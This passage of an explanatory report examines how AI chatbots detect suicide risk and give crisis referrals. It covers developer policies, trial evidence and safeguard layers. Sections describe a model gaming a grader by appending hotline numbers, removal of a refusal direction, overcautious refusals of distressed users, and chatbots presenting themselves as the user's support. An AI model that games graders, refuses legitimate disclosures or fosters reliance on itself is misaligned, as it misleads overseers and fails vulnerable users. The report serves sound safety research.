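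Clinicians reached better agreement, about 0.77, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where they rated simulated conversations with a structured suicide-risk rubric. This figure isn't directly comparable with that of Jafari and colleagues, because the materials and the rating task differed. The rubric can't fully explain the higher agreement, because Jafari's psychiatrists also had one. The difference probably comes from what the raters had to judge. Raters can agree more easily on whether a reply gave crisis contacts, or whether the bot presented itself as a therapist, than on how good the reply was.

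Somebody therefore has to choose between safety and engagement before the raters start, and record the choice in writing under their own name. The items should be narrow enough to answer yes or no. The trigger proposed above, whether two of three clinicians would want to ask, is narrower than a quality score, but an operator should still measure agreement on it before relying on it. Where clinicians remain split on a case, the specification should mark it as contested and accept more than one reply, because failing a chatbot for agreeing with one psychiatrist over another measures very little.

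### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The large developers have published some of these choices. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbid its models to encourage or enable self-harm and describe how they should respond. The model should let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and give crisis resources, ideally for their location. It should not change the subject or leave the conversation. It may ask questions to understand the situation, and if the danger seems imminent, it should direct the user to emergency services.

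Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgment and has less text specific to suicide. When life is at risk, Claude should still point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, and operators cannot override this. Users may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Either company may have changed its text since.

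OpenAI's is the easier of the two to test, because a reader can check most of its instructions against a transcript. Anthropic's floor matters more to users of companion apps built by other companies, since it applies even when the operator's system prompt doesn't mention suicide. Both are much clearer about how the model should reply than about when. "Signs of risk" and "imminent" serve as triggers, like New York's "expressions", and neither document specifies how many weak signs are enough or how far back the model should look.

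The scores that developers report depend on such definitions. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. The two companies tested different subjects, and each used its own definition of a good answer. A start-up that licenses one of these models can't use either score as evidence that its own app meets New York's law. It would have to run its own test cases through the app as users see it.

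## Does a crisis referral help the person who gets it?

The statutes require a referral, but an operator can comply in full even if nobody it refers ever contacts a crisis service. A referral helps only if the message appears, the person contacts the service, and the contact leaves them better off. Each of these needs its own evidence, and an operator's record of the messages it sent is evidence only of the first.

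When a user states suicidal thoughts plainly, the large general-purpose chatbots now give a crisis referral almost every time. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in the first reply, and nearly all the referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line. The scripts opened with explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, and the researchers used the models without a system prompt, so a companion app with a persona may do worse.

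### From the message to the call

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* provides the best evidence on whether people act on a referral. It reports a trial that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran in 2017 on Koko, an app where users post about stressful situations and reply to one another. A classifier, with human moderators for the uncertain cases, identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. The trial compared a plain referral with an enhanced one. It can't show the effect of a referral compared with none, because all of these users saw a list of crisis services.

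Koko had randomly assigned each user to one of two groups at sign-up. The control group saw the list and went on using the app. The app asked the other group how likely they were to use the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not calling, and could tap one to read a short message that addressed it. Just over half (53.1%) chose "I just want to chat", 42.5% didn't want the police called, and 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense.

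A median of about 11 hours later, users answered a question about whether they had tried any of the services. In the enhanced group 48.9% said yes, against 39.8% of the control group, or roughly one extra person for every 11 who got the enhanced version. But only 41.3% of users responded. Counting everyone else as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. These results rely on users' own reports, and Morris is a co-founder of Koko. It is also unclear what produced the gain, because the reason a user read about made no difference. The question about their intentions may have been enough.

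*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) offers limited evidence from a Dutch trial of visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to make contact. Of 1,222 people randomly assigned to two groups, 772 finished. Participants chose a reason for their reluctance, then got either a message tailored to that reason or a general text. In the tailored group, 33.1% clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% in the other group, a difference well within chance. The tailored message did slightly raise how likely people said they were to call later.

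The two results are consistent if the benefit comes from asking people about their reluctance, since both Dutch groups answered that question. Another possible, less encouraging explanation is that such messages change what people report more than what they do, since the Dutch trial recorded clicks while Koko relied on users' answers.

Studies of chatbot users have weaker designs, and their results are no more encouraging. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, not even those whom the chatbot had repeatedly told to do so. Only four had been actively suicidal at the time, and even in a random sample, zero out of 53 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Yet 60% took another useful step: 22% used a coping skill that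 the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to someone they knew.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of them. These suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), though the interval allows for a modest effect in either direction. People whose chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). The survey can't establish cause; for example, a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has just mentioned having one.

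### Is the caller better off?

Most research on crisis lines compares callers' distress before and after the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, covers nine studies of telephone lifelines, including three on the US lifeline. All nine reported less suicidal distress afterwards. In a 2007 US study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight crisis centers and reached 380 of them again in the following weeks. Suicidality fell during the call, and hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling afterwards.

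These results are encouraging, but people tend to call at their worst moment, and some would have felt better a few hours later anyway. A comparison group would help separate the effect of the call from this natural recovery. But leaving a random half of suicidal callers unanswered would be unethical, and *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found few randomized trials. It also reports a study in which 41.9% of 654 callers to the US lifeline followed through on a referral, and rates that study at high risk of bias. If the figure is roughly right, more than half of these callers, who had already been willing to phone for help, didn't follow through.

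Callers can remain at risk after a completed call. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* describes 1,656 young people whom researchers managed to follow after a call to a Chinese hotline. Within 12 months, 16.8% had engaged in a suicidal act. Because there was no comparison group, we cannot tell whether the rate would have been higher if they had never called.

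There is fairly good evidence that people who call a crisis line feel better, but weak evidence that chatbot users call when referred. No study appears to have followed people from a chatbot's message to a later outcome.

### When a referral feels like rejection

A referral might also do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a chatbot abruptly switches from warm conversation to a scripted hotline message, a distressed user can feel rejected. The user is then left alone with the distress, which could raise the risk the message was meant to reduce.

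There is evidence that some users react this way. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. One man felt he was losing a friend when the chatbot would no longer talk to him. A professional thought a bare crisis number could make people feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them". One respondent to Ajmani and colleagues' survey became frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and eventually went to sleep without calling.

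We don't know how common such reactions are. Tang and colleagues drew their test scenarios largely from online complaints, and only 13 of the users they surveyed had experienced a refusal. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, though he lived ten minutes from a crisis center. The professionals still generally favored referral because they thought letting a chatbot handle a crisis alone was riskier.

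Much of this criticism concerns refusals, but the referral statutes don't require a chatbot to stop talking after it gives the number. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to an explicit disclosure, the favorite was to acknowledge the user and then show standard crisis resources. People were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The researchers also scored how much each person preferred resources or a handoff to continued engagement. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. A designer who has never been suicidal may therefore overestimate how welcome a handoff would be. But the exchange was hypothetical, and a person in crisis may not prefer what would keep them safest.

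A chatbot that keeps talking with the user also risks replacing the help it recommended. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the scripted user declined each referral, up to ten times. On average, the least persistent chatbot kept recommending outside help through 0.01 refusals and the most persistent through 9.94. The chatbots that gave up sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, then answered the first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," though it also asked about the user's safety in the same reply.

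Repeating the number isn't much better. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop interacting. A good crisis volunteer would ask why the person doesn't want to call. In the audit, chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies after users had refused it, but asked what was stopping them in only 173 (2.0%). Oregon's duty of further intervention applies when the user has seen the referral and keeps talking.

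### Referrals for people who are not at risk

Real risk is rare, so false alarms will be common, and the mildest harm they do is irritation. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who had told a chatbot that a single drink made him more tired than it used to. The chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt infantilized and began to wonder what the system would do with what he told it. That was a medical referral, but an unnecessary crisis message could easily have the same effect.

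Users may also learn to avoid the subject. The evidence is thin. Another of the interviewed users switched to a different company's chatbot after refusals, and a clinician described clients who, after she escalated their case, said they would tell her nothing more. Nobody seems to have measured how many chatbot users stop mentioning suicide after an unwanted referral. An operator would have trouble noticing this, because people who keep quiet look the same in its data as people who are well.

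Unwanted contact with the police is the most serious harm a referral can cause, and probably the least frequent. Displaying a crisis line's number doesn't send anyone to the user. But if the user calls and the crisis line judges the danger imminent, it may trace their location and involve the police. The app in the Koko trial told its users that this happens in less than 1% of cases. Fear of it is far more common. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared being hospitalized because nobody else could take over his care. False alarms do much more harm when an operator contacts emergency services itself, so it would need far higher precision than an operator that only displays a number.

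A referral can still be useful to someone who appears to have been flagged by mistake. Of the users flagged in the Koko trial, 281 said they weren't in crisis and 264 said they had written about someone else. Among those who answered the follow-up, 40.7% of the first group and 47.8% of the second reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of the denials were inaccurate, since the fears that keep people from calling can also keep them from admitting to a crisis.

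### Does asking about suicide make it more likely?

Research gives little support to the common worry that asking someone directly about suicide could put the idea into their head. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies of people exposed to questions or other content about suicide. Suicidal ideation fell slightly afterwards, by about an eighth of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.13), and by nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm.

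Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues used a stricter comparison, between people whom researchers had asked about suicide and people who had not been asked. Across eight studies, they found no significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress, but they wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarizes a randomized trial of screening in schools that Gould also led. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who didn't, and among high-risk students, answering the questions was associated with less distress.

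In this research, people answered questionnaires or interviewers, usually with some plan for anyone found to be at risk. The results don't cover a chatbot that asks about suicide and then handles the answer badly, but they do make the fear of planting an idea a poor reason to avoid the question. Asking also helps detection. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, an automated assessment of people's written answers missed much of their suicidality until the researchers added an explicit question about it.

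### What to specify beyond the number

The direct question has the best support, so a specification can require it in the first reply unless the user has already answered it. A tester can check for the question as easily as for a crisis line number. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 72.6% of first replies already asked about the user's safety.

If the user declines the referral, the next reply should ask what makes it hard to reach out and then address that reason. This is only a reasonable bet, because it is supported by one positive trial with self-reported outcomes, while another trial found no change in behavior. The answers have to be accurate, especially about the police. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built for this purpose on if-then rules. An operator could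 also use such rules and have clinicians check each answer in advance, instead of having the model generate answers on the spot. The referral should also offer text as well as voice, since 13.7% of the reluctant Koko users gave the lack of a phone as a reason.

The evidence for suggesting that a user contact a friend or relative is only correlational, and the suggestion can be inappropriate. One respondent to the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had no support except a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. The chatbot should therefore ask whom the user would feel safe talking to before it suggests anyone. The evidence for acknowledging the disclosure before giving the number, and for staying in the conversation afterwards, comes from users' stated preferences. Both practices have little downside, provided that the chatbot doesn't offer itself as a substitute for other help.

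Nobody has yet tested how many times a chatbot should repeat a crisis referral after a user refuses it, so an operator has to pick a number and record it as a judgment. The operator can also count how many users tap the crisis link, as the Dutch trial did, to get at least one measure of what happens after the message appears.

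## How is the required behavior built into a chatbot?

An operator's specification may call for a referral in the next reply, a direct question about suicidal thoughts, and a follow-up if the user declines help. No single component of a chatbot does all of this, so large operators divide the work among several layers of software and sometimes staff. This section describes the layers in roughly the order a message reaches them, though products differ and some layers run at the same time.

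### From the message to the screen

A classifier may check the message first. In December 2025, Anthropic explained that on Claude.ai, its consumer site, a small model scans the active conversation for moments when crisis resources could help. The company accepts false alarms. Under its published protocol, the system also looks for users who want to help someone else and for fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm.

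Most flags for suicide risk are likely to be false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, if a classifier scored single messages with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The 0.05% estimate is rough because OpenAI needed a detector to make it.

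Outsiders can send test messages to a classifier and check whether anything appears on the screen, but they can't see its score or threshold, or count the cases it misses among real users. In its protocol, Anthropic promises to evaluate its detection systems regularly but gives no error rates.

Operators can change the system prompt in minutes, so they tend to use it for late repairs. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, reviewers at Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. The company added wording to the Claude.ai system prompt to steer the model away from this, but that only partly solved the problem, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic had also relied largely on prompt changes when the previous model, Fable 5, got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

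A model can follow its prompt loosely, and the prompt applies only to the product that contains it. A start-up that uses Claude through the API, the connection for software developers, does not get the Claude.ai prompt and has to write its own. When an operator publishes its prompt, as Anthropic does, outsiders can check the prompt's effect fairly well by buying API access to the model and running the same conversations with and without the prompt. They cannot make that comparison for a companion app that keeps its prompt secret.

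The model then writes its reply. Its trained behavior is the only layer present in every product built on the model. This layer also fails in the most ways. The model may overlook a user's disclosure of distress, refuse to engage, or give the right crisis line number alongside bad advice. Anyone with access to the model can test this behavior, but only by sampling its replies. Good results when signs of distress appear together in one message don't show that the model will respond well when the same signs are scattered through a conversation, where Peart and colleagues found that safeguards weaken.

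A conversation-level monitor checks for risk that no single message shows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one that also works across separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. Meeting Colorado's duty to escalate repeated indicators requires a similar monitor.

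A monitor fails if it never records a weak sign, if the note expires too early, or if the note is wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that could affect a later conversation. An outside tester could open two accounts, mention distress in only one, and hold the same ambiguous conversation in both. A difference in the replies would suggest that the memory works, but the tester would not know what the note contained.

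Some operators also route a conversation to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some chats with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said it chose them because they apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

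Routing helps only if the second model is better, and which model is better can change. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 a score of 0.959 on a test of self-harm intent, against 0.893 for the fast version. On a newer mental health test, the reasoning version scored 0.466, while an October 2025 update raised the fast version from 0.251 to 0.944. Unless OpenAI had also updated the reasoning version, routing a user to it during a mental health emergency other than suicide could then have produced a worse reply. Outsiders can't examine this unless the product shows which model answered.

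The next component is the banner, which the interface displays beside the conversation. Claude.ai's banner lets the user chat with a trained person, call a helpline or look up local services in a directory covering more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a separate detection system triggers the banner, which then does not reappear for about two hours. If a passing remark triggers it and the user describes a plan forty minutes later, the second referral has to come from the model's reply. A specification that requires a new referral whenever severity rises would need an exception to the two-hour pause.

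Human review is the last layer and the least visible. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The number of cases is also a problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people a week for every million users. Reviewers may also read a conversation too late. An inspector needs the team's records to check this layer, because testing it from outside would mean staging a crisis, which would take reviewers' time away from real ones and might still produce no visible result.

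### Why a banner is easier to verify than a reply

Once the classifier has produced a score, ordinary code can show the banner if the score is above the threshold and the user hasn't seen a banner in the last two hours. A tester with access to the software can supply a high score and check whether the banner appears. The same input gives the same result until somebody changes the software. The tester can repeat the check for each country and type of phone, and confirm that the links work.

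A language model generates a reply by sampling each word or piece of a word from a probability distribution, so the same conversation can produce a referral nine times and omit it the tenth. If a tester runs a conversation *n* times and every reply contains the referral, the true rate of omission could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without an omission, the rate could still be about 1%, and those runs cover only one wording of one disclosure. An operator can make the reply to that wording more repeatable by reducing the randomness of the sampling, but this does not show how the model would reply to a different wording.

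But the tester who supplied the high score did not test the hard part, which is the classifier that produces the score in real use. If the classifier has 90% sensitivity, one in ten people at risk will not see a banner, however reliable the display code is. The classifier's mistakes are at least easier to reproduce, since it usually gives the same text the same score.

A second layer reduces the misses, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of people at risk and the model alone also fails to refer 10%. If the two failed independently, only 1% would get no referral. But cases that are hard for one are probably hard for the other. Both may miss a message about finding a new home for the dog, for example. In the worst case, they miss the same people and 10% still get no referral. An operator that multiplies the error rates of its layers will therefore overstate its protection,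 so it has to test them together.

### Training on clinicians' answers

Training starts with written guides, which OpenAI calls "taxonomies". They describe the features of a sensitive conversation, along with good and bad replies. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them worked on the update it released in October 2025. Their work included writing ideal replies, rating and analyzing replies from different models, and giving general advice.

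The example replies are material for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a narrower set of texts. Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. The clinician's answer acknowledges how bad that feels, asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and gives a crisis line. Engineers feed the model the conversation and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that each successive piece of the clinician's answer becomes more probable. In symbols, they reduce

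loss = −Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*),

where *x* is the conversation and *yₜ* is the piece of the answer at position *t*. With enough varied examples, the model also gives such answers to messages that no clinician has seen.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model what is wrong with a bad answer, which fine-tuning on good answers doesn't do directly. The model writes several replies to the same conversation, graders score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Clinicians can't grade every reply in a large training run, so developers commonly train a second model to predict human scores or have a language model grade replies using a rubric. Anthropic bases its reward partly on people's preferences between replies and partly on data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. Its in-house experts advise on which behavior to encourage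 in sensitive conversations.

Any disagreement among the graders carries over into the reward. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If a model learned to copy one clinician's judgment perfectly, another clinician would still disagree with it about a quarter of the time.

### A hotline number in every sad conversation

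A model learns whatever raises its score, which may not be what the clinicians intended. A grader can check whether a reply includes a crisis number more easily than whether the model used good judgment in giving it. If every training conversation involves real risk, the model can earn the point by adding the number whenever a user sounds sad. A model that learns to do this will also give the number to someone whose cat has died and who shows no sign of being at risk.

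The grading rule sets how far this goes. Suppose the grader awards one point for a referral to a user at risk, subtracts *c* points for a referral to anyone else, and gives nothing when there is no referral. If the conversation suggests a probability *p* that the user is at risk, adding the number earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the model does best to refer when the risk is above 20%. With no penalty, it does best to refer every time. Whoever writes the rubric is choosing a threshold, just as the owner of a classifier does, and may not notice.

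A poorly designed test would reward the same habit, because it might check for the hotline number and pass a reply that ignores everything the user wrote. Even tests with harmless conversations can miss the problem. Anthropic reports a 0% over-refusal rate in this area for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, but that rate counts harmless requests that the model declines to engage with. A chatbot that answered every harmless request and added a hotline each time would also score 0%. Anthropic's multi-turn tests do cover this problem by checking whether the model offers resources "without being overbearing".

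Developers can counter the habit by training the chatbot on conversations about grief, ordinary bad days and crime fiction as well as real crises, and by penalizing unneeded referrals. They can also grade the rest of the reply. But each correction adds a judgment on which clinicians may differ, whereas everyone can agree on whether a reply includes a phone number.

### Refusal inside the model

Training can also have the opposite effect and make a model turn distressed users away. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They presented each post alone, with a label describing its content, with a response protocol that clinicians on the team helped write, or with both the label and the protocol. A language model then judged whether each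 reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving false information.

When given only the post, Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused to engage in 21% to 28% of cases, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B refused in 10% to 19%, and most of the other models almost never did. But models that engaged often did so badly, with at least one fault in 13% to 64% of replies.

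The label reduced refusals and ignored disclosures in the models prone to them, but it didn't make those models safer. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Gemma-3-27B, given labeled posts from X, ignored the disclosure about half as often as before, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of the inaccuracies were irrelevant or untrustworthy support resources. These errors resemble the hotline problem, in which the model identifies the topic correctly but gives a reply that only looks helpful.

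The clinicians' protocol worked much better. It reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced refusals in the models prone to them. With both the label and the protocol, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

To see where the refusals came from, Goel and colleagues examined activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a text as it passes through a model. They averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

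*d* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

This gives a direction in the model's internal space associated with refusal. The requests had nothing to do with suicide, but how far a disclosure's activations pointed in that direction still predicted whether Phi and Llama would refuse it, with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training models to refuse dangerous requests seems to have also made them more likely to refuse people who were only describing their distress.

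The researchers then removed the direction. If *h* is an activation and *u* is *d* scaled to length one, they replaced *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

which leaves everything else in the activation alone. On sets of posts chosen to include many refusals, Llama's refusal rate fell from between 30% and 39% to below 1%. But in five of six comparisons across the two models, faulty replies became more common. On the Reddit posts, Llama's went from 48% to 72%, and it mentioned suicide or self-harm in 53% of replies, down from 74%.

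They also tried the reverse with Phi-4-mini, keeping the protocol in place but restoring the part of the refusal signal that it had suppressed. On the Reddit posts, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but faulty replies stayed below 4%, compared with 45% without the protocol. So most of the protocol's benefit did not come from reducing refusals. The study did not isolate a separate internal signal for suicide risk. In an exploratory look at 20 poor replies from three even smaller models, they found cases where concepts related to suicide were active but other patterns, such as the format of a supportive letter, shaped the reply.

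Rewarding a model for not refusing is therefore a poor training target. It would push the model towards the state the researchers produced by removing the direction, in which it was talkative and often wrong. The reward has to cover what a good reply contains. Refusal training data should also include disclosures of distress that the model should engage with, alongside requests for instructions that it should decline. Operators who can't retrain a model can still use the result, because the protocol was only text in the prompt. If they pass a classifier's flag to the model, they should include instructions for responding to it.

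The size of the gain is less certain. The posts were single messages written for social media, and most of the models were small. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so the protocol's requirements may have largely matched what the judge was checking.

### What the developers measured

OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements from their work on training, though each result belongs to a particular test.

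| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025: over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, graded automatically | 77% compliant (GPT-5, August version) | 91% (GPT-5, October version) |
| OpenAI, October 2025: 630 replies or comparisons judged by clinicians | GPT-4o as baseline | 52% fewer undesired answers (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic, December 2025: multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 56% appropriate (Opus 4.1) | 86% (Opus 4.5) |
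| Anthropic, December 2025: continuing real conversations that older models had begun | 36% appropriate (Opus 4.1) | 91% (Opus 4.5) |
| OpenAI, May 2026: long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Not stated | Safe responses "improved by 50%" |
| OpenAI, May 2026: risk spread over several conversations | Not stated | Improved by 39% (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
| Anthropic, September 2026: multi-turn, no system prompt | 58% appropriate (Fable 5) | 60% (Fable 5.1) |
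| Anthropic, September 2026: multi-turn, with the Claude.ai prompt | 100% appropriate (Fable 5) | 94% (Fable 5.1) |

The measured effect of OpenAI's October update depended on the test. Compliance rose by 14 points, to 91%, on the company's hard conversations, but the August and October versions both scored 0.893 on its standard test of self-harm intent. In the standard tests, a language model checks that the reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, and a cold or useless reply can pass. The harder evaluation measures compliance with the fuller description of good behavior in the taxonomies. OpenAI picked the conversations for this evaluation because they were likely to cause failures, so 91% is not the rate in everyday use. For real traffic, the company estimated that the rate of replies falling short of its guidance had dropped by 65%.

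The May figures are harder to interpret because they lack a starting point. If "improved by 50%" is a relative change, safe replies may have gone from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic's 86% from 2025 and 60% from 2026 aren't comparable, because the company revises its tests between releases. In the 2026 version, another Claude model plays the user from a description that policy experts wrote, and a conversation counts as appropriate only if the model being tested behaves well throughout. The margin of error on the 60% is 14 points, about what one would expect from 50 conversations. The two-point gain over Fable 5 and the drop from 100% to 94% on Claude.ai could both easily be chance.

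Fable 5.1 scored 94% with Anthropic's own prompt and 60% without any prompt. The difference hardly showed on single messages, where the model scored 100% with the prompt and 99.3% without it. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the API to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. The 60% and 94% scores don't include the live monitoring that the company adds in production, so the finished product may do better than 94%.

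Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found things a score would not show. Fable 5.1 asked about suicidal thoughts more often than the previous model and no longer promised that calling a crisis line could never lead to contact with emergency services. But it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, in the same replies that urged them to seek support. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found similarly uneven behavior when it tested Claude for use by teenagers, whom Claude.ai does not allow. Crisis resources appeared when users signaled suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but Claude often misjudged when to inform users, listen to them or refer them for help.

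## How often are indirect disclosures missed, and how can the misses be counted?

Chatbots now almost always answer a plain statement of suicidal thoughts with a crisis referral, but they respond much less reliably to indirect disclosures. Nobody knows exactly how much less, because the experiments measure slightly different things and operators have no list of the users their systems missed.

### Explicit and implicit messages

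*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on explicit and implicit messages. The explicit messages were 309 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. GPT-4 wrote the implicit ones, about 1,200 short first-person texts. Many combined a situation such as debt or a breakup with hints that the speaker felt detached from life, and some added a distorted thought, such as treating one failure as proof that nothing will ever improve.

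GPT-4 also graded the replies. An appropriate reply had to offer more than general reassurance and encourage the user to seek professional or social support, without dismissing the user's feelings, deepening their distress, or encouraging reliance on the AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, replied appropriately to 96.1% of the explicit posts but only 51.9% of the implicit texts. The table compares its results with those of four of the other models.

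| Model | Appropriate replies, explicit | Appropriate replies, implicit | Implicit, with a hint that the user is in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 51.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9% | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.4% | 31.2% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 48.8% |

The 51.9% does not measure sensitivity, because a reply that recognizes the despair but offers only reassurance fails, just like one that treats the message as small talk. DeepSeek-R1's average reply-quality score fell much less, from 89.6 to 83.5 out of 100, so many of the failed replies were probably kind but incomplete. The comparison is also confounded, because real people wrote one set of messages and GPT-4 wrote the other.

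The last column helps separate failures of recognition from failures of response. The hint was only that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult, yet it raised Gemini's score almost to its level on explicit posts. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly able to respond but fail to recognize when they should. This fits Gemini well but GPT-3.5 less well, because the hint also raised GPT-3.5's score on the explicit posts from 31.1% to 58.9%, and those posts had nothing hidden to recognize.

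All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these scores are historical. The same is true of the scores in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and several Llama models. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two prompts for each of five symptoms, including suicidal ideation. In one suicidal-ideation prompt, the user mentions having just lost a job and then asks an ordinary factual question whose answer a person at risk could misuse. The models responded appropriately to the suicidal-ideation prompts about 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, but that figure covers all five symptoms, so the 13-point difference is only a rough comparison.

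One of GPT-4o's replies in that experiment expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then supplied the information. A test that checked only for a referral would have passed this reply.

Recognizing some signs of suicide risk takes cultural knowledge. Peart and colleagues describe 15-turn simulations by Wei and colleagues in which the user mentioned an everyday purchase, a planned trip or something else that people from a particular culture would connect with suicide. GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Newer models did better, but even the best missed the risk in more than half of its responses. The percentages would fit 2, 3 and 15 responses out of 36, so the sample may have been small.

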